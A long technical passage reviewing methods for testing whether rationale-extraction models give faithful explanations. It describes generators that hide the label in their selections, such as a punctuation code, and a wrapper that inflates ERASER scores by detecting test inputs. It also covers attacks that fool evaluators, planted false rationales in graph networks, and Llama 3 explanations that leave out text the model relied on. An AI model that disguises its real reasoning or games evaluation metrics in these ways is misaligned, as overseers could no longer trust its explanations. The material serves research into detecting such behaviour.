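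In a select-then-predict model, the problem is partly reversed. The predictor has trained only on rationales, so a full review is unlike its training data. This makes p(ŷ | X), which appears in both scores, the least reliable number in the calculation. A separate classifier trained on full reviews has the opposite problem, since an isolated comma is unlike its training data. The table assumes for convenience that this classifier outputs 0.50 for the comma, but a real one might give it a confident label for no good reason.

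Hase and colleagues address this by adding a second copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens randomly removed. This made the classifiers much more robust to deletions and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. But it only works during training, so it cannot correct the scores of an existing model.

### What a good score means

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether sufficiency identifies words that a model can learn from. They trained four small language models on six datasets with human-marked words. They then retrained each model with a reward for attending to the marked words, and separately trained models to find those words. If good sufficiency scores meant informative rationales, datasets with good scores should have produced larger gains.

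This did not happen reliably. The most promising result was a correlation of −0.49 for BERT between the sufficiency score and the benefit of attention training, but it was not significant with only six data points. Sufficiency was unrelated to how easily a model could find the marked words.

Contrary to expectations, the models were more likely to classify a text correctly when its sufficiency score was high, meaning that the rationale alone did badly. On the task where attention training helped BERT most, the retrained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

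This result may partly follow from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues appear to have used the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted label. With two classes, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 has misclassified the text, and the score cannot exceed 0.2. A score above 0.5 is possible only when the model classifies the text correctly. Their broader point does not depend on this result, because a sufficiency score always compares the rationale with the full text. If the model relies on a shortcut elsewhere in the text, an informative rationale can get a bad score.

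Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often agree in practice. Muscato and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between them across different ways of training hate speech classifiers. They call this a trade-off, but low sufficiency scores and high comprehensiveness scores are both good, so models tended to do well on both measures or badly on both.

The scores can still rank individual rationales in opposite orders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four input features, which can stand for four words. The model's score for its predicted label is 20 when all four are present.

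| Words selected | Score with only these words | Score without these words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

The pair of words 2 and 3 ranks first on sufficiency, while the pair of words 3 and 4 ranks first on comprehensiveness. Deleting word 1 alone lowers the score by 12, far more than deleting any other single word, but the pair that includes it ranks last on both measures.

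Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not measurement errors. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, or that those words are enough to produce it. One claim can be true when the other is false, so they recommend choosing a score based on the explanation's purpose. Their case study is the notice that US law requires lenders to send rejected applicants, giving the main reasons for the decision.

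Their example has no generator and no code, so a conflict between the two scores does not by itself indicate degeneration. Agreement between them does not rule it out either. With the comma code, the comma is enough for the predictor, but a user needs to know whether the comma is evidence about the beer. Neither score measures that if the probabilities come from the model's own predictor.

### High scores and broken snippets

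Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared these scores with a lawyer's judgement. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation (F1 of 0.77), then extracted rationales with several methods. MaRC, an earlier method by Brinner and Zarrieß, searches for a short selection of text that preserves the prediction and whose removal damages it. ISR tries several ways of ranking words and keeps the result whose deletion changes the prediction most.

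MaRC had the best normalised scores, 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and random words scored 0.25 and 0.45. The legal expert then read the extracted words from ten cases without the surrounding text. In seven of the ten cases, the expert found that MaRC's words neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one. The expert found the same for ISR's words in nine cases. Many of the rationales were broken snippets such as "000.8. on 28" or "stated that, based".

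MaRC's high scores are less impressive than they seem, because the method optimises almost exactly what they measure. It also selected more text than a second expert who marked the same cases by hand (5,183 tokens against 3,959). In a different test, the classifier received only the words selected as rationales. Its F1 was 0.58 with MaRC's rationales, close to the 0.51 for random words and well below the 0.73 for words chosen by attention weights.

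The expert's verdict does not prove that the scores were wrong about the classifier. A model with an F1 of 0.77 may really use dates and paragraph numbers, in which case the snippets would be faithful and the problem would lie in the model. The study is also small, with ten cases and one expert, and its methods explain an ordinary classifier after the fact. It still shows that rationales can get the best scores available and be mostly unreadable, as one would also expect if they were a code.

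### A predictor trained on the complement

A more direct test for degeneration is to look for evidence in the words that the generator left out. The researcher freezes the generator, removes its rationales from the training texts, and trains a new predictor on what remains:

minimise Σ H(Y, pred_c((1 − M) ⊙ X)).

The result is the accuracy of pred_c on the complements of the test texts. Because pred_c was trained on complements, these inputs resemble its training data. With the comma code, the complements contain almost all the evidence, so accuracy should be close to that of a classifier trained on full texts.

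*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* applied this test to beer reviews cut down to the remarks about appearance. The models selected about eight words in four pieces. The label-aware, or "introspective", generator receives a label predicted from the full text. Training also includes an adversary, the complement predictor, and penalises the generator if this adversary does too well compared with the main predictor.

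| Selection | Accuracy from rationale | Accuracy from complement |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| RNP | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| RNP with adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-aware generator | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-aware generator with adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The label-aware generator's rationales were as useful to its predictor as the full text, yet removing them barely lowered the new predictor's accuracy. Removing random words lowered it more. The difference of 2.7 points could partly be chance, but the generator clearly did not remove much of the evidence. With the adversary, complement accuracy fell by 12 points, while accuracy from the rationale fell by less than two.

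The size of that improvement is uncertain. For the two models without an adversary, the researchers trained an independent predictor on the complement. For the two with one, the figure seems to come from the adversary, which was trained while the generator kept changing its selections. A new predictor trained on the complement might have found more evidence there.

High complement accuracy suggests that a rationale is degenerate but does not prove it, because reviews repeat themselves. From the review of the cloudy beer, the label-aware model with the adversary selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which is a sensible rationale. It left out "sediment", "washed out", "swamp water" and "no head", which are enough to show that the review was negative. Eight words cannot cover all the evidence in such a review. This is why complement accuracy stayed above 73% even when the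 training penalised it, far above the 51.3% for an empty complement.

Other tasks in the paper show that the adversary's effect on the complement depends on the text. When the models classified the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, the adversary cut the label-aware model's complement accuracy from 56.6% to 29.1%, and single sentences have less room for repetition than longer texts. On AskUbuntu, where the task is to find similar questions about a computer operating system, the label-aware model with the adversary scored 48.6 from the rationale and 48.4 from the complement on a measure of ranking quality. The paper attributes this small gap partly to the large number of informative words in each question, and partly to training that may have stopped too early.

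The mask can also inflate complement accuracy. The complement has zeros in place of the rationale, so the new predictor can detect which positions the generator selected. A first-word or last-word code would then reveal the label even if the complement held no other evidence, and harmless differences in rationale length could have a similar effect. Removing these zeros and joining the remaining words before training the new predictor would make the rationale's position harder to infer.

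Another check is to ask people to guess the label from the complement. Two evaluators read reviews with the rationale words replaced by asterisks, guessed the sentiment, and said whether they had enough information. With RNP's rationales removed, they guessed correctly 63.5% of the time and reported too little information for 43.5% of reviews. For the label-aware model with the adversary, the figures were 58.0% and 54.0%. Both accuracies are well below those of the trained complement predictors, which may have used gaps in the text or statistical patterns that people do not notice. The researchers did not run this test on the label-aware model without the adversary, the one most likely to have used a code.

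### Readings that should raise suspicion

Jacovi and Goldberg observed in 2020 that researchers mostly used deletion tests to show that an explanation method was unfaithful by finding a case where it failed. Good scores are weaker evidence because several kinds of bad rationale can produce them. The table shows the expected readings in five situations. "Full-text classifier" means a separate classifier that was trained on full texts but receives only the rationale.

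| Situation | Model's own accuracy | Rationale F1 | Full-text classifier's accuracy | Complement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation code | High | Very low | Near guessing | High |
| Same uninformative sentence every time | Low | Very low | Low | High |
| Sentence about a correlated aspect | Moderate | Very low | Low to moderate | High |
| One strong phrase from a repetitive review | High | Low to moderate | High | High |
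| All the evidence plus a hidden cue | High | High | High | Low |

A model is most suspicious when it predicts almost as well from its rationales as a classifier does from full texts, but a separate classifier cannot recover the label from the same words. The model's predictor must then be getting information that the other classifier does not find in the words. The case is stronger if complement accuracy is at least as high as accuracy after deleting the same number of random words. The label-aware generator meets this condition on the appearance reviews, and it also had high accuracy and poor agreement with human marks in the experiment on full reviews. RNP's result on the appearance reviews is less suspicious because its complement accuracy was 8.5 points below its accuracy after random deletion.

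The separate classifier is the least reliable part, since it may fail only because short fragments differ from the texts it was trained on. Training it on randomly masked texts, as the scoring model EVAL-X is trained, reduces this risk. Even then, a generator that shows all the evidence and adds a cue would pass every test in the table.

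## Scores that test whether the selection encodes the label

A classifier that was not trained alongside the generator has not learned the generator's code, so it can be used to test how well the selected words themselves predict the label. It must be trained on incomplete texts to handle short rationales, but if those texts are the generator's own rationales, it can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues avoid this by training their evaluator, EVAL-X, on texts with randomly hidden words.

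### An evaluator trained on random masks

To train EVAL-X, the researcher flips a fair coin for every word in a training text and replaces about half of the words with a mask token. The evaluator learns to predict the label from what remains:

maximise Σ log q(Y | mask(X, r)), where each rₜ is 1 or 0 with probability ½.

The random mask r does not depend on the text, so the pattern of missing words gives no information about the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that, for every set of positions v, a perfectly trained evaluator outputs P(Y | x_v), the probability of the label given the words at those positions, regardless of how the positions were chosen. The researcher then freezes the evaluator, gives it the generator's rationales for the test texts, and compares its accuracy with that of the model's own predictor. If the evaluator is much less accurate, this suggests that the predictor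 was using something other than the words.

An earlier test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") trains a new model on inputs that the generator has masked. Jethani and colleagues point out that this model can learn how the masks encode the label.

Their clearest demonstration uses L2X, the model that identified handwritten digits from one pixel per image. Puli and colleagues describe the selected pixels as black background. EVAL-X identified only 11.4% of the digits from the same pixels, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The table also includes INVASE and BASE-X, which are jointly trained like L2X, and REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks as EVAL-X does.

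| Model | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few or no pixels. INVASE is harder to interpret because it selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. Selections that vary so little can encode little about the label.

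Part of INVASE's drop may come from the evaluator, EVAL-X. Random masks keep about 392 of a digit image's 784 pixels, so EVAL-X gets almost no training on very small selections. Similarly, random masks keep about 73 words of a 145-word review, and almost never as few as ten. A low score can therefore mean that the evaluator is inaccurate on short rationales.

Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluator, EVAL-X, on simulated data with 11 inputs, few enough to train a separate model on each of the 2,048 possible subsets. They compared AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. EVAL-X's figures were too low by at most 0.027, and REAL-X scored highest under both EVAL-X and the separate models. This is reassuring for small problems, but a review has far too many subsets for such a check.

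On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, the three jointly trained models were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors, but EVAL-X reached only 52% to 54% from their selections. Two radiologists then ranked the selections of these models and REAL-X for 50 X-rays. They ranked REAL-X best, with an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 to 3.57 for the others. REAL-X's selections also scored best under EVAL-X.

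### Codes made from informative words

A background pixel used as a code is easy to detect because it is uninformative by itself. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) instead built codes from words that indicate sentiment. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

In their word-frequency code, an ordinary BERT classifier reads a whole film review and predicts its label. The code then selects the review's most typical words for that label, based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. Anyone with the frequency table can recover the predicted label from the selected words every time. The rationale depends on the classifier only through its predicted label, so it cannot show how the classifier reached that label. It resembles the disguised selector that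 Zheng and colleagues describe, which shows the most positive or negative words depending on a hidden decision.

Jethani and colleagues said that encoding should cause a sharp decline in the evaluator's accuracy. Hsia and colleagues defined a sharp decline as a drop of more than 10%. Their classifier was 92.5% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of EVAL-X on the selected words, averaged over five evaluators.

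| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

By this standard, EVAL-X detects the code at one and five words but misses it at ten or more. The ten-word result is close to the limit, with a spread of 5.4 points between evaluators, so some of them would probably have detected the code.

The good score at 100 words is not obviously a mistake, because 100 words typical of one sentiment should predict the label well. However, the classifier's hidden decision determines which words the user reads, and the evaluator's accuracy does not measure this.

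Hsia and colleagues also attacked the evaluator. Someone with access to EVAL-X can search a review for a single word that makes it output the desired label, and EVAL-X's accuracy then exactly matches the classifier's. For an attack without access, they trained four substitute evaluators on the same data and selected words by majority vote. With one word, EVAL-X was 84.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for the model under test. The figures were 80.0% and 92.5% with ten words, and 91.0% and 92.5% with 100. The one-word result is the most worrying, since EVAL-X was supposed to be especially good at detecting codes that short.

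The same paper shows how to inflate ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. A wrapper around the classifier detects whether the input is a full text, a rationale or a complement. It leaves predictions on full texts unchanged, but outputs complete confidence in the label for a rationale and none for a complement. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly selected words from 0.01 to 0.65. The experiment shows that a model can improve these scores without changing its predictions or rationales on real reviews, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a wrapper.

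### A code in three bits

Puli and colleagues analyse the weakness of EVAL-X with an example small enough to calculate by hand. The input consists of three independent fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. If c = 0, the label copies b in the same way. The generator can select only one bit, a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. It therefore always selects the relevant bit but never selects c, even though c determines whether a or b is relevant.

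Suppose the rationale is a = 1. A predictor that trained with this generator can infer that c = 1, so it gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9. But among all inputs with a = 1, half have c = 0, and their labels depend on b instead. For those inputs, the label is 1 half the time. The value of a alone therefore supports a probability of only

P(Y = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7.

The increase from 0.7 to 0.9 comes entirely from the fact that the generator selected a.

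Puli and colleagues score EVAL-X by the average logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, and scores closer to zero are better. A perfect evaluator gives the label that matches the displayed bit a probability of 0.7, and the match holds in 90% of cases. The encoding generator therefore scores

0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

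For comparison, Puli and colleagues use a generator that always selects c. It cannot encode the label because its selection never varies. But c alone gives no information about the label, so the generator's EVAL-X score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. EVAL-X therefore ranks the encoding selection above one that does not encode the label.

Always selecting c is a weak alternative because no one would want that rationale. Always selecting a is better, but its score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61 is still well below −0.44.

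A result by Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, implies that no one-bit selection can do better than −0.61 without leaking information. They define label leakage by essentially the same equation that Puli and colleagues use for encoding, and add a condition against leaking the values of unselected inputs. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it reveals. When every combination of input values is possible, a selector limited to one input must therefore choose it without looking at any values. In the three-bit example, the best such choice is to always select a or always select b.

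The problem does not show up in accuracy. EVAL-X predicts that the label equals the displayed bit and is right 90% of the time, which is as accurate as any model that sees all three bits can be. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several codes also matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC. Hsia and colleagues used these two measures, so some of the failures they found may be due to the measures rather than the evaluator.

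### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if no selection with the best possible score encodes the label. They call it a strong detector if every selection that does not encode the label scores higher than every selection that does.

EVAL-X, scored with log-probabilities, is provably a weak detector. It reaches its maximum only if the selected words predict the label exactly as well as the full text does. In that case, knowing which words the generator selected adds no information about the label, because the full text determines the selection.

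Limiting the rationale's length can make this maximum unattainable. In the three-bit example, the code is one of the best selections a generator limited to one bit can make, so optimising EVAL-X could produce it.

This happened with REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid codes. When Puli and colleagues trained it to select a single input, it reproduced the three-bit kind of code on at least 80% of their simulated inputs. In an image task, it did so on the whole dataset.

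Oosterhuis and colleagues found leakage in REAL-X with a different method. They constructed a problem with ten binary inputs and calculated the approximate maximum accuracy possible without leakage for each number of selected inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two inputs, although the formula for the label uses all ten. This calculation requires knowing exactly how the data were generated, so it isn't possible for real reviews.

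ROAR is not even a weak detector. Puli and colleagues analyse it as a test on the complement, in which a selection scores well if a new model cannot predict the label from the unselected inputs. In the three-bit example, the unselected inputs are c and the irrelevant bit, which carry no information about the label, so the code gets a perfect score. The complement predictor described in the previous section would fail in the same way.

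As originally described in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, FRESH trains and tests its classifier only on the extracted rationales. Puli and colleagues instead describe it as another test on the unselected inputs, one that deletes the selected inputs rather than masking them, so their proof is about a different procedure.

Their conclusion still holds for FRESH as originally described. In the three-bit example, a classifier trained on the rationales would learn that the label matches the displayed bit 90% of the time. It would not need to distinguish a from b. The code would therefore score as well as the full input.

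FRESH trains the two components separately, but this also fails to rule out encoding. FRESH can use attention weights to choose its rationales, and Puli and colleagues construct an attention model whose most heavily weighted input encodes the label. The FRESH paper acknowledges that the method cannot readily explain why it selected a particular rationale.

### Measuring and penalising the hidden information

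ENCODE-METER, a score by Puli and colleagues, directly measures how much the fact of selection reveals about the label. As before, E_v is 1 if the generator selected exactly the positions v, and 0 otherwise. The score is

φ = average of I(E_v; Y | x_v = a) over the generator's rationales (v, a),

where a now stands for the words at positions v. For each rationale, the formula measures how much uncertainty about the label would remain for someone who knew only those words. It then measures how much of that uncertainty would disappear if the person also learned whether the generator had selected them. Puli and colleagues prove that φ is zero exactly when the generator does not encode.

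In the three-bit example, the rationale a = 1 alone gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.611 nats. The generator selects a in the half of these inputs where c = 1, and knowing this raises the probability to 0.9 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.325. In the other half it selects b, and knowing that a was not selected lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the uncertainty to 0.693. The average uncertainty is then 0.509, so knowing the selection removes about 0.10 nats. The other rationales give the same result by symmetry.

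STRIPE-X combines the two scores:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER.

The weight α sets the size of the penalty for encoding. Puli and colleagues use α = 20 in all their experiments, and the table uses the same value for the three-bit example.

| Selection | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
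| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| c and the bit it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The last selection is the best rationale. It varies from input to input but does not encode the label, because it reveals c, the only thing that determines the choice.

The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector uses −H(Y) as a threshold. This is the score for knowing only how common each label is, or −0.69 for two equally common labels. A rationale that does not encode cannot score lower, because a correct evaluator never does worse on average by taking the words into account. A rationale that does encode has an EVAL-X score of at most −H(Y|X), the score for the full text. This exceeds −H(Y) by I(X; Y), the information that the full text contains about the label. If α × φ is larger than I(X; Y), the encoding rationale's STRIPE-X score must fall below −H(Y). In the three-bit example, I(X; Y) is 0.37 nats,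 so any α above about 3.6 is enough.

However, α is chosen in the proof after the code is known. A weaker code needs a larger α, and no fixed value detects every code. Suppose a generator displays all three bits 90% of the time and uses the code otherwise, depending on an unrelated fourth input. ENCODE-METER is then only about 0.0006 nats, and with α = 20 the generator scores about −0.35, which is better than always selecting a. A score below the dividing line is therefore evidence of a code, but a generator that encodes can also score above it.

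### Estimating the scores

For real texts, the probabilities in these formulas are unknown, so Puli and colleagues estimate them with two trained models. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record which positions the generator selects in each text.
2. Train a label model, which plays the role of EVAL-X. Apply a selection from one text to a different, randomly chosen text, and have the model predict that text's label from the visible words.
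3. Train a selection model to predict which positions the generator selected, given the words at a set of positions. Train it both with and without the correct label as an additional input.
4. For each test rationale, draw possible labels from the label model. Measure how much each label changes the selection model's output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The average is the estimate of ENCODE-METER.

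The label model trains on selections taken from other texts, so the masks have realistic lengths but carry no information about the label. This should reduce a problem with coin-flip masks, which almost never produce short rationales.

In the three-bit example, a perfect selection model that receives a = 1 gives a 50% probability that the generator selected a. If the model is also given the label, the probability rises to 64% when the label is 1 and falls to 17% when it is 0. If the generator's selection did not encode the label, adding the label would not change the probability. Averaging the divergences for the two labels gives the same 0.10 nats as before.

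Puli and colleagues also describe an alternative that uses no selection model. A generative model fills in the hidden part of the input in many ways that fit a given label. The researcher runs the generator on each completed input and records how often it selects the same positions. This avoids training a new selection model for each generator, but the generative model must produce realistic inputs.

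### Results on images and film reviews

Puli and colleagues first tested the scores on simulated data similar to the three-bit example, with two irrelevant inputs added. They used a position-based code, a prediction-based code and a marginal code, which selects the relevant input but omits the one that makes it relevant. EVAL-X wrongly ranked the marginal code, at about −0.4, above a constant selection, at about −0.6. STRIPE-X scored all three codes below −0.69 and the constant selection above it.

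The next set of images combines coloured patches with photographs of cats and dogs. Each image has one photograph at the top right and another at the bottom right. The label depends on whether the top photograph is a dog if the colour is blue, and on the bottom photograph if it is red. In the table, higher scores are better for all three measures.

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
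| Colour and the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based code | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based code | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal code | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR cannot distinguish two of the codes from the best selection, and EVAL-X ranks the same two above the constant selection. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three codes last.

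The marginal code came closer to passing STRIPE-X than the ranking suggests. The difference between its EVAL-X and STRIPE-X scores is 0.46, which implies an ENCODE-METER of about 0.023 nats at α = 20. If every photograph were perfectly recognisable, the true value would be about 0.22. The patches are only 32 pixels wide, so blurry animals may explain some of the gap, but the models probably missed much of the hidden information. With α = 10, the code would have scored about −0.64 and would not have been flagged as encoding.

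The last experiment tested Llama 3 on 10,000 of the artificial film reviews described earlier, in which a closing sentence may reverse the two adjectives. Its explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and an ENCODE-METER value of 0.114 nats. The resulting STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the dividing line of −0.69.

The score identified a real omission, since Llama 3 usually left out the closing sentence even though the prompt told it to include every word it relied on. The prompt also asked for as few words as possible, so the omission may partly result from that instruction. The result shows that these explanations encode the label, but not how often Llama 3's explanations would do so with a different prompt or with natural reviews.

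### The cost of a reliable score

The label and selection models for the film reviews were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The whole experiment, including Llama 3's explanations, took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

The number of possible selections is a bigger obstacle. The selection model needs enough examples of each selection to learn when the generator makes it. Even with short artificial reviews, Puli and colleagues scored only the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews. A generator that picks ten words from a 145-word beer review has about 8 × 10¹⁴ possible selections, and most of the ones it makes will occur only once. The method is better suited to generators that select one whole sentence, since a review has relatively few sentences.

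Estimation errors can also give a good generator a bad score. At α = 20, an error of 0.01 nats in ENCODE-METER changes the final score by 0.2. In the three-bit example, always selecting a scores only 0.08 above the dividing line, so an error of just over 0.004 nats could misclassify it as a code. With a smaller α, this risk is lower but more real codes go undetected.

Errors in the label model can have the opposite effect. Puli and colleagues imagine an evaluator that wrongly predicts a positive label with certainty from one meaningless input and a negative label with certainty from another. A generator with access to the label can select whichever input matches it and get a perfect EVAL-X score. The one-word attack by Hsia and colleagues exploits the same kind of error in a real evaluator.

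An evaluator that does better with the rationales than with the full texts is a warning sign. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this can happen if the explanation method has access to the correct label. In their example, a patient's notes include the phrase "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission to hospital given the full notes is 55%. An explanation that leaves out "denies" might raise the apparent chance to 80%. Using the correct label to choose what to omit can make that label look more certain than it should.

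They also prove that a method without access to the correct label cannot beat the full text on average if the evaluator is accurate. A generator has no such access on test reviews, so if its rationales score better than the full reviews, the likely cause is an inaccurate evaluator or chance variation in a small test set. Puli and colleagues interpret one experiment in *Don't be fooled*, on images of the retina, as an example of an inaccurate evaluator.

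Even a perfect estimate of ENCODE-METER would miss a generator that shows all the evidence and adds a cue, because such a rationale need not encode the label. STRIPE-X never tests the predictor, so it cannot show whether the predictor uses the evidence or the cue.

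## Planted rationales and altered inputs

To measure how often a score misses false rationales, researchers need rationales they know are false. Ordinary training does not supply them, because nobody knows in advance whether a model will learn a code. The skewed generator starts with a known code, but joint training can then change it. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026), Azzolin, Teso and colleagues instead train models to keep showing a rationale that cannot contain the reason for the label.

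Their models classify graphs, which consist of nodes and the edges that link them. A molecule can be represented as a graph of atoms, and a sentence as a graph of words. Self-explaining graph neural networks (GNNs) work much like RNP. A generator scores the nodes, a predictor classifies the graph using those scores, and the user sees the high-scoring nodes as the rationale.

### The anchor-set theorem

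In Azzolin and colleagues' example, each graph contains varying numbers of red and blue nodes, plus exactly one green and one violet node. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. The green and violet nodes carry no information about the label because every graph has both.

Suppose the generator counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The predictor outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. The model is always right, but its rationale never includes any of the red or blue nodes that determine the label.

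The green and violet nodes form an anchor set, the paper's term for a set with one node per label, all present in every graph. According to the theorem, if the data have an anchor set, selecting the anchor node for the correct label achieves the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that the generator makes definite choices and selects at least one node. The proof covers the training objectives of five published models.

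The argument is simplest for one of them, SMGNN. Its loss consists of the cross-entropy, a penalty of λ/n for each selected node in a graph of n nodes, and a penalty for scores between zero and one. The colour code has a cross-entropy of zero, selects one node, and uses only scores of zero and one. Its loss is therefore λ/n, which could be reduced only by selecting nothing. Selecting all the red and blue nodes in a graph with 60 of them would give a more faithful rationale, but the selection penalty would be 60 times as large.

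Jethani and colleagues had already proved that a penalty on each selected feature favours one-feature codes. The new theorem applies this idea to the losses of particular models, and Azzolin and colleagues extend it to codes made of several nodes. If the uninformative pieces are no larger than the real evidence, the penalty for selecting them is no higher.

The theorem shows that a code can be an optimal solution, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't determine what the code means. Swapping green and violet in both components leaves the loss unchanged, so two models with the same loss can produce the same rationale for opposite labels.

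### Planting the rationale

Azzolin and colleagues planted such codes in three models, SMGNN, GSAT and DIR, by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the generator for selecting a chosen node for each label. Their four datasets were the coloured nodes, images of handwritten digits, molecules, and sentences from film reviews. In the review sentences, they removed any commas and full stops, then added one of each to every sentence. The planted rationale was the comma for negative sentences and the full stop for positive ones, much like the code Chang and colleagues describe.

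Accuracy on the reviews fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 82.6% for GSAT, from 84.3% to 82.3% for DIR, and from 83.1% to 82.8% for SMGNN. The rationales of GSAT and DIR matched the planted ones with an F1 of at least 95%. SMGNN's F1 was 96.5% on the validation sentences but only 59% on the test sentences, which are shorter than the training sentences.

### Which scores reject it

The researchers then checked how often different faithfulness metrics rejected the planted rationales. Most of the metrics alter the graph and rerun the whole model, including the generator, unlike a sufficiency score that gives the rationale only to the predictor. A comma code easily passes that kind of sufficiency test. When the model is rerun, however, deleting "terrible" from a negative sentence may change the generator's hidden decision, so that it selects the full stop instead of the comma.

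A sufficiency metric rejects a rationale if changing the rest of the graph changes the prediction. A necessity metric rejects it if changing the rationale does not change the prediction. Metrics that sample random changes get 50 attempts per graph. The table shows the percentage of planted rationales that each metric rejected, so higher is better. The last column gives the range across the three models.

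| Metric | What it changes | Reviews: SMGNN | Reviews: GSAT | Reviews: DIR | Coloured nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Deletes everything outside the rationale | 8% | 51% | 50% | 12–32% |
| RFid− | Deletes random edges outside the rationale | 4% | 14% | 5% | 0–11% |
| Suf | Swaps in the complement of another graph with the same label | 14% | 7% | 12% | 0–3% |
| Fid+ | Deletes the rationale | 44% | 19% | 9% | 15–27% |
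| CF | Adds noise to the generator's scores | 23% | 37% | 42% | 5–50% |
| EST | Deletes random nodes and edges outside the rationale | 54% | 62% | 49% | 48–49% |

Several of the failures have simple explanations. Deleting edges hardly affects a model that counts nodes. Suf adds evidence for the same label, so the generator is unlikely to choose a different punctuation mark. Necessity metrics are a poor fit because the predictor uses the code. Deleting the comma can change the prediction even though the comma is not why the generator chose "negative".

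### How EST works

EST, the extension sufficiency test, is the metric that Azzolin and colleagues propose. For a graph G with rationale R, it is defined as

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G.

Here f is the whole model and d measures the difference between two predictions. G′ is any version of the graph that keeps the rationale and some, all or none of the rest. The maximum is large if even one deletion changes the prediction substantially, whereas an average could stay small if most deletions are harmless.

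Testing every G′ would take too long, so EST tests a random sample of them. Each sample keeps the rationale, and keeps each other node and each remaining edge with probability one half. EST runs the model on each sample and rejects the rationale if any sample changes the predicted label or leaves the model close to undecided.

EST rejected 94% to 100% of the planted rationales on the digits and molecules, but only about half on the reviews and the coloured nodes. Fid− did as well as EST for DIR on the reviews.

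Sampling probably explains part of the shortfall on the coloured nodes. If a graph has 31 blue nodes and 29 red ones, deleting half the nodes at random will often reverse the majority. With 60 blue and 20 red, random deletion will almost never reverse it in 50 attempts, although deleting all the blue nodes would. In a test of GSAT on this dataset, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65% with more samples, while the other metrics gained little.

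The reviews may have a different problem. Deleting words can only remove evidence for a label, not add evidence for the other one. If the model labels neutral text "negative", deleting complaints from a negative sentence will not change its label. EST would then mostly catch the planted rationales for positive sentences, which are about half of them. This cannot be a general limit for tasks with two labels, because the molecules also have two and EST rejected nearly all of their planted rationales.

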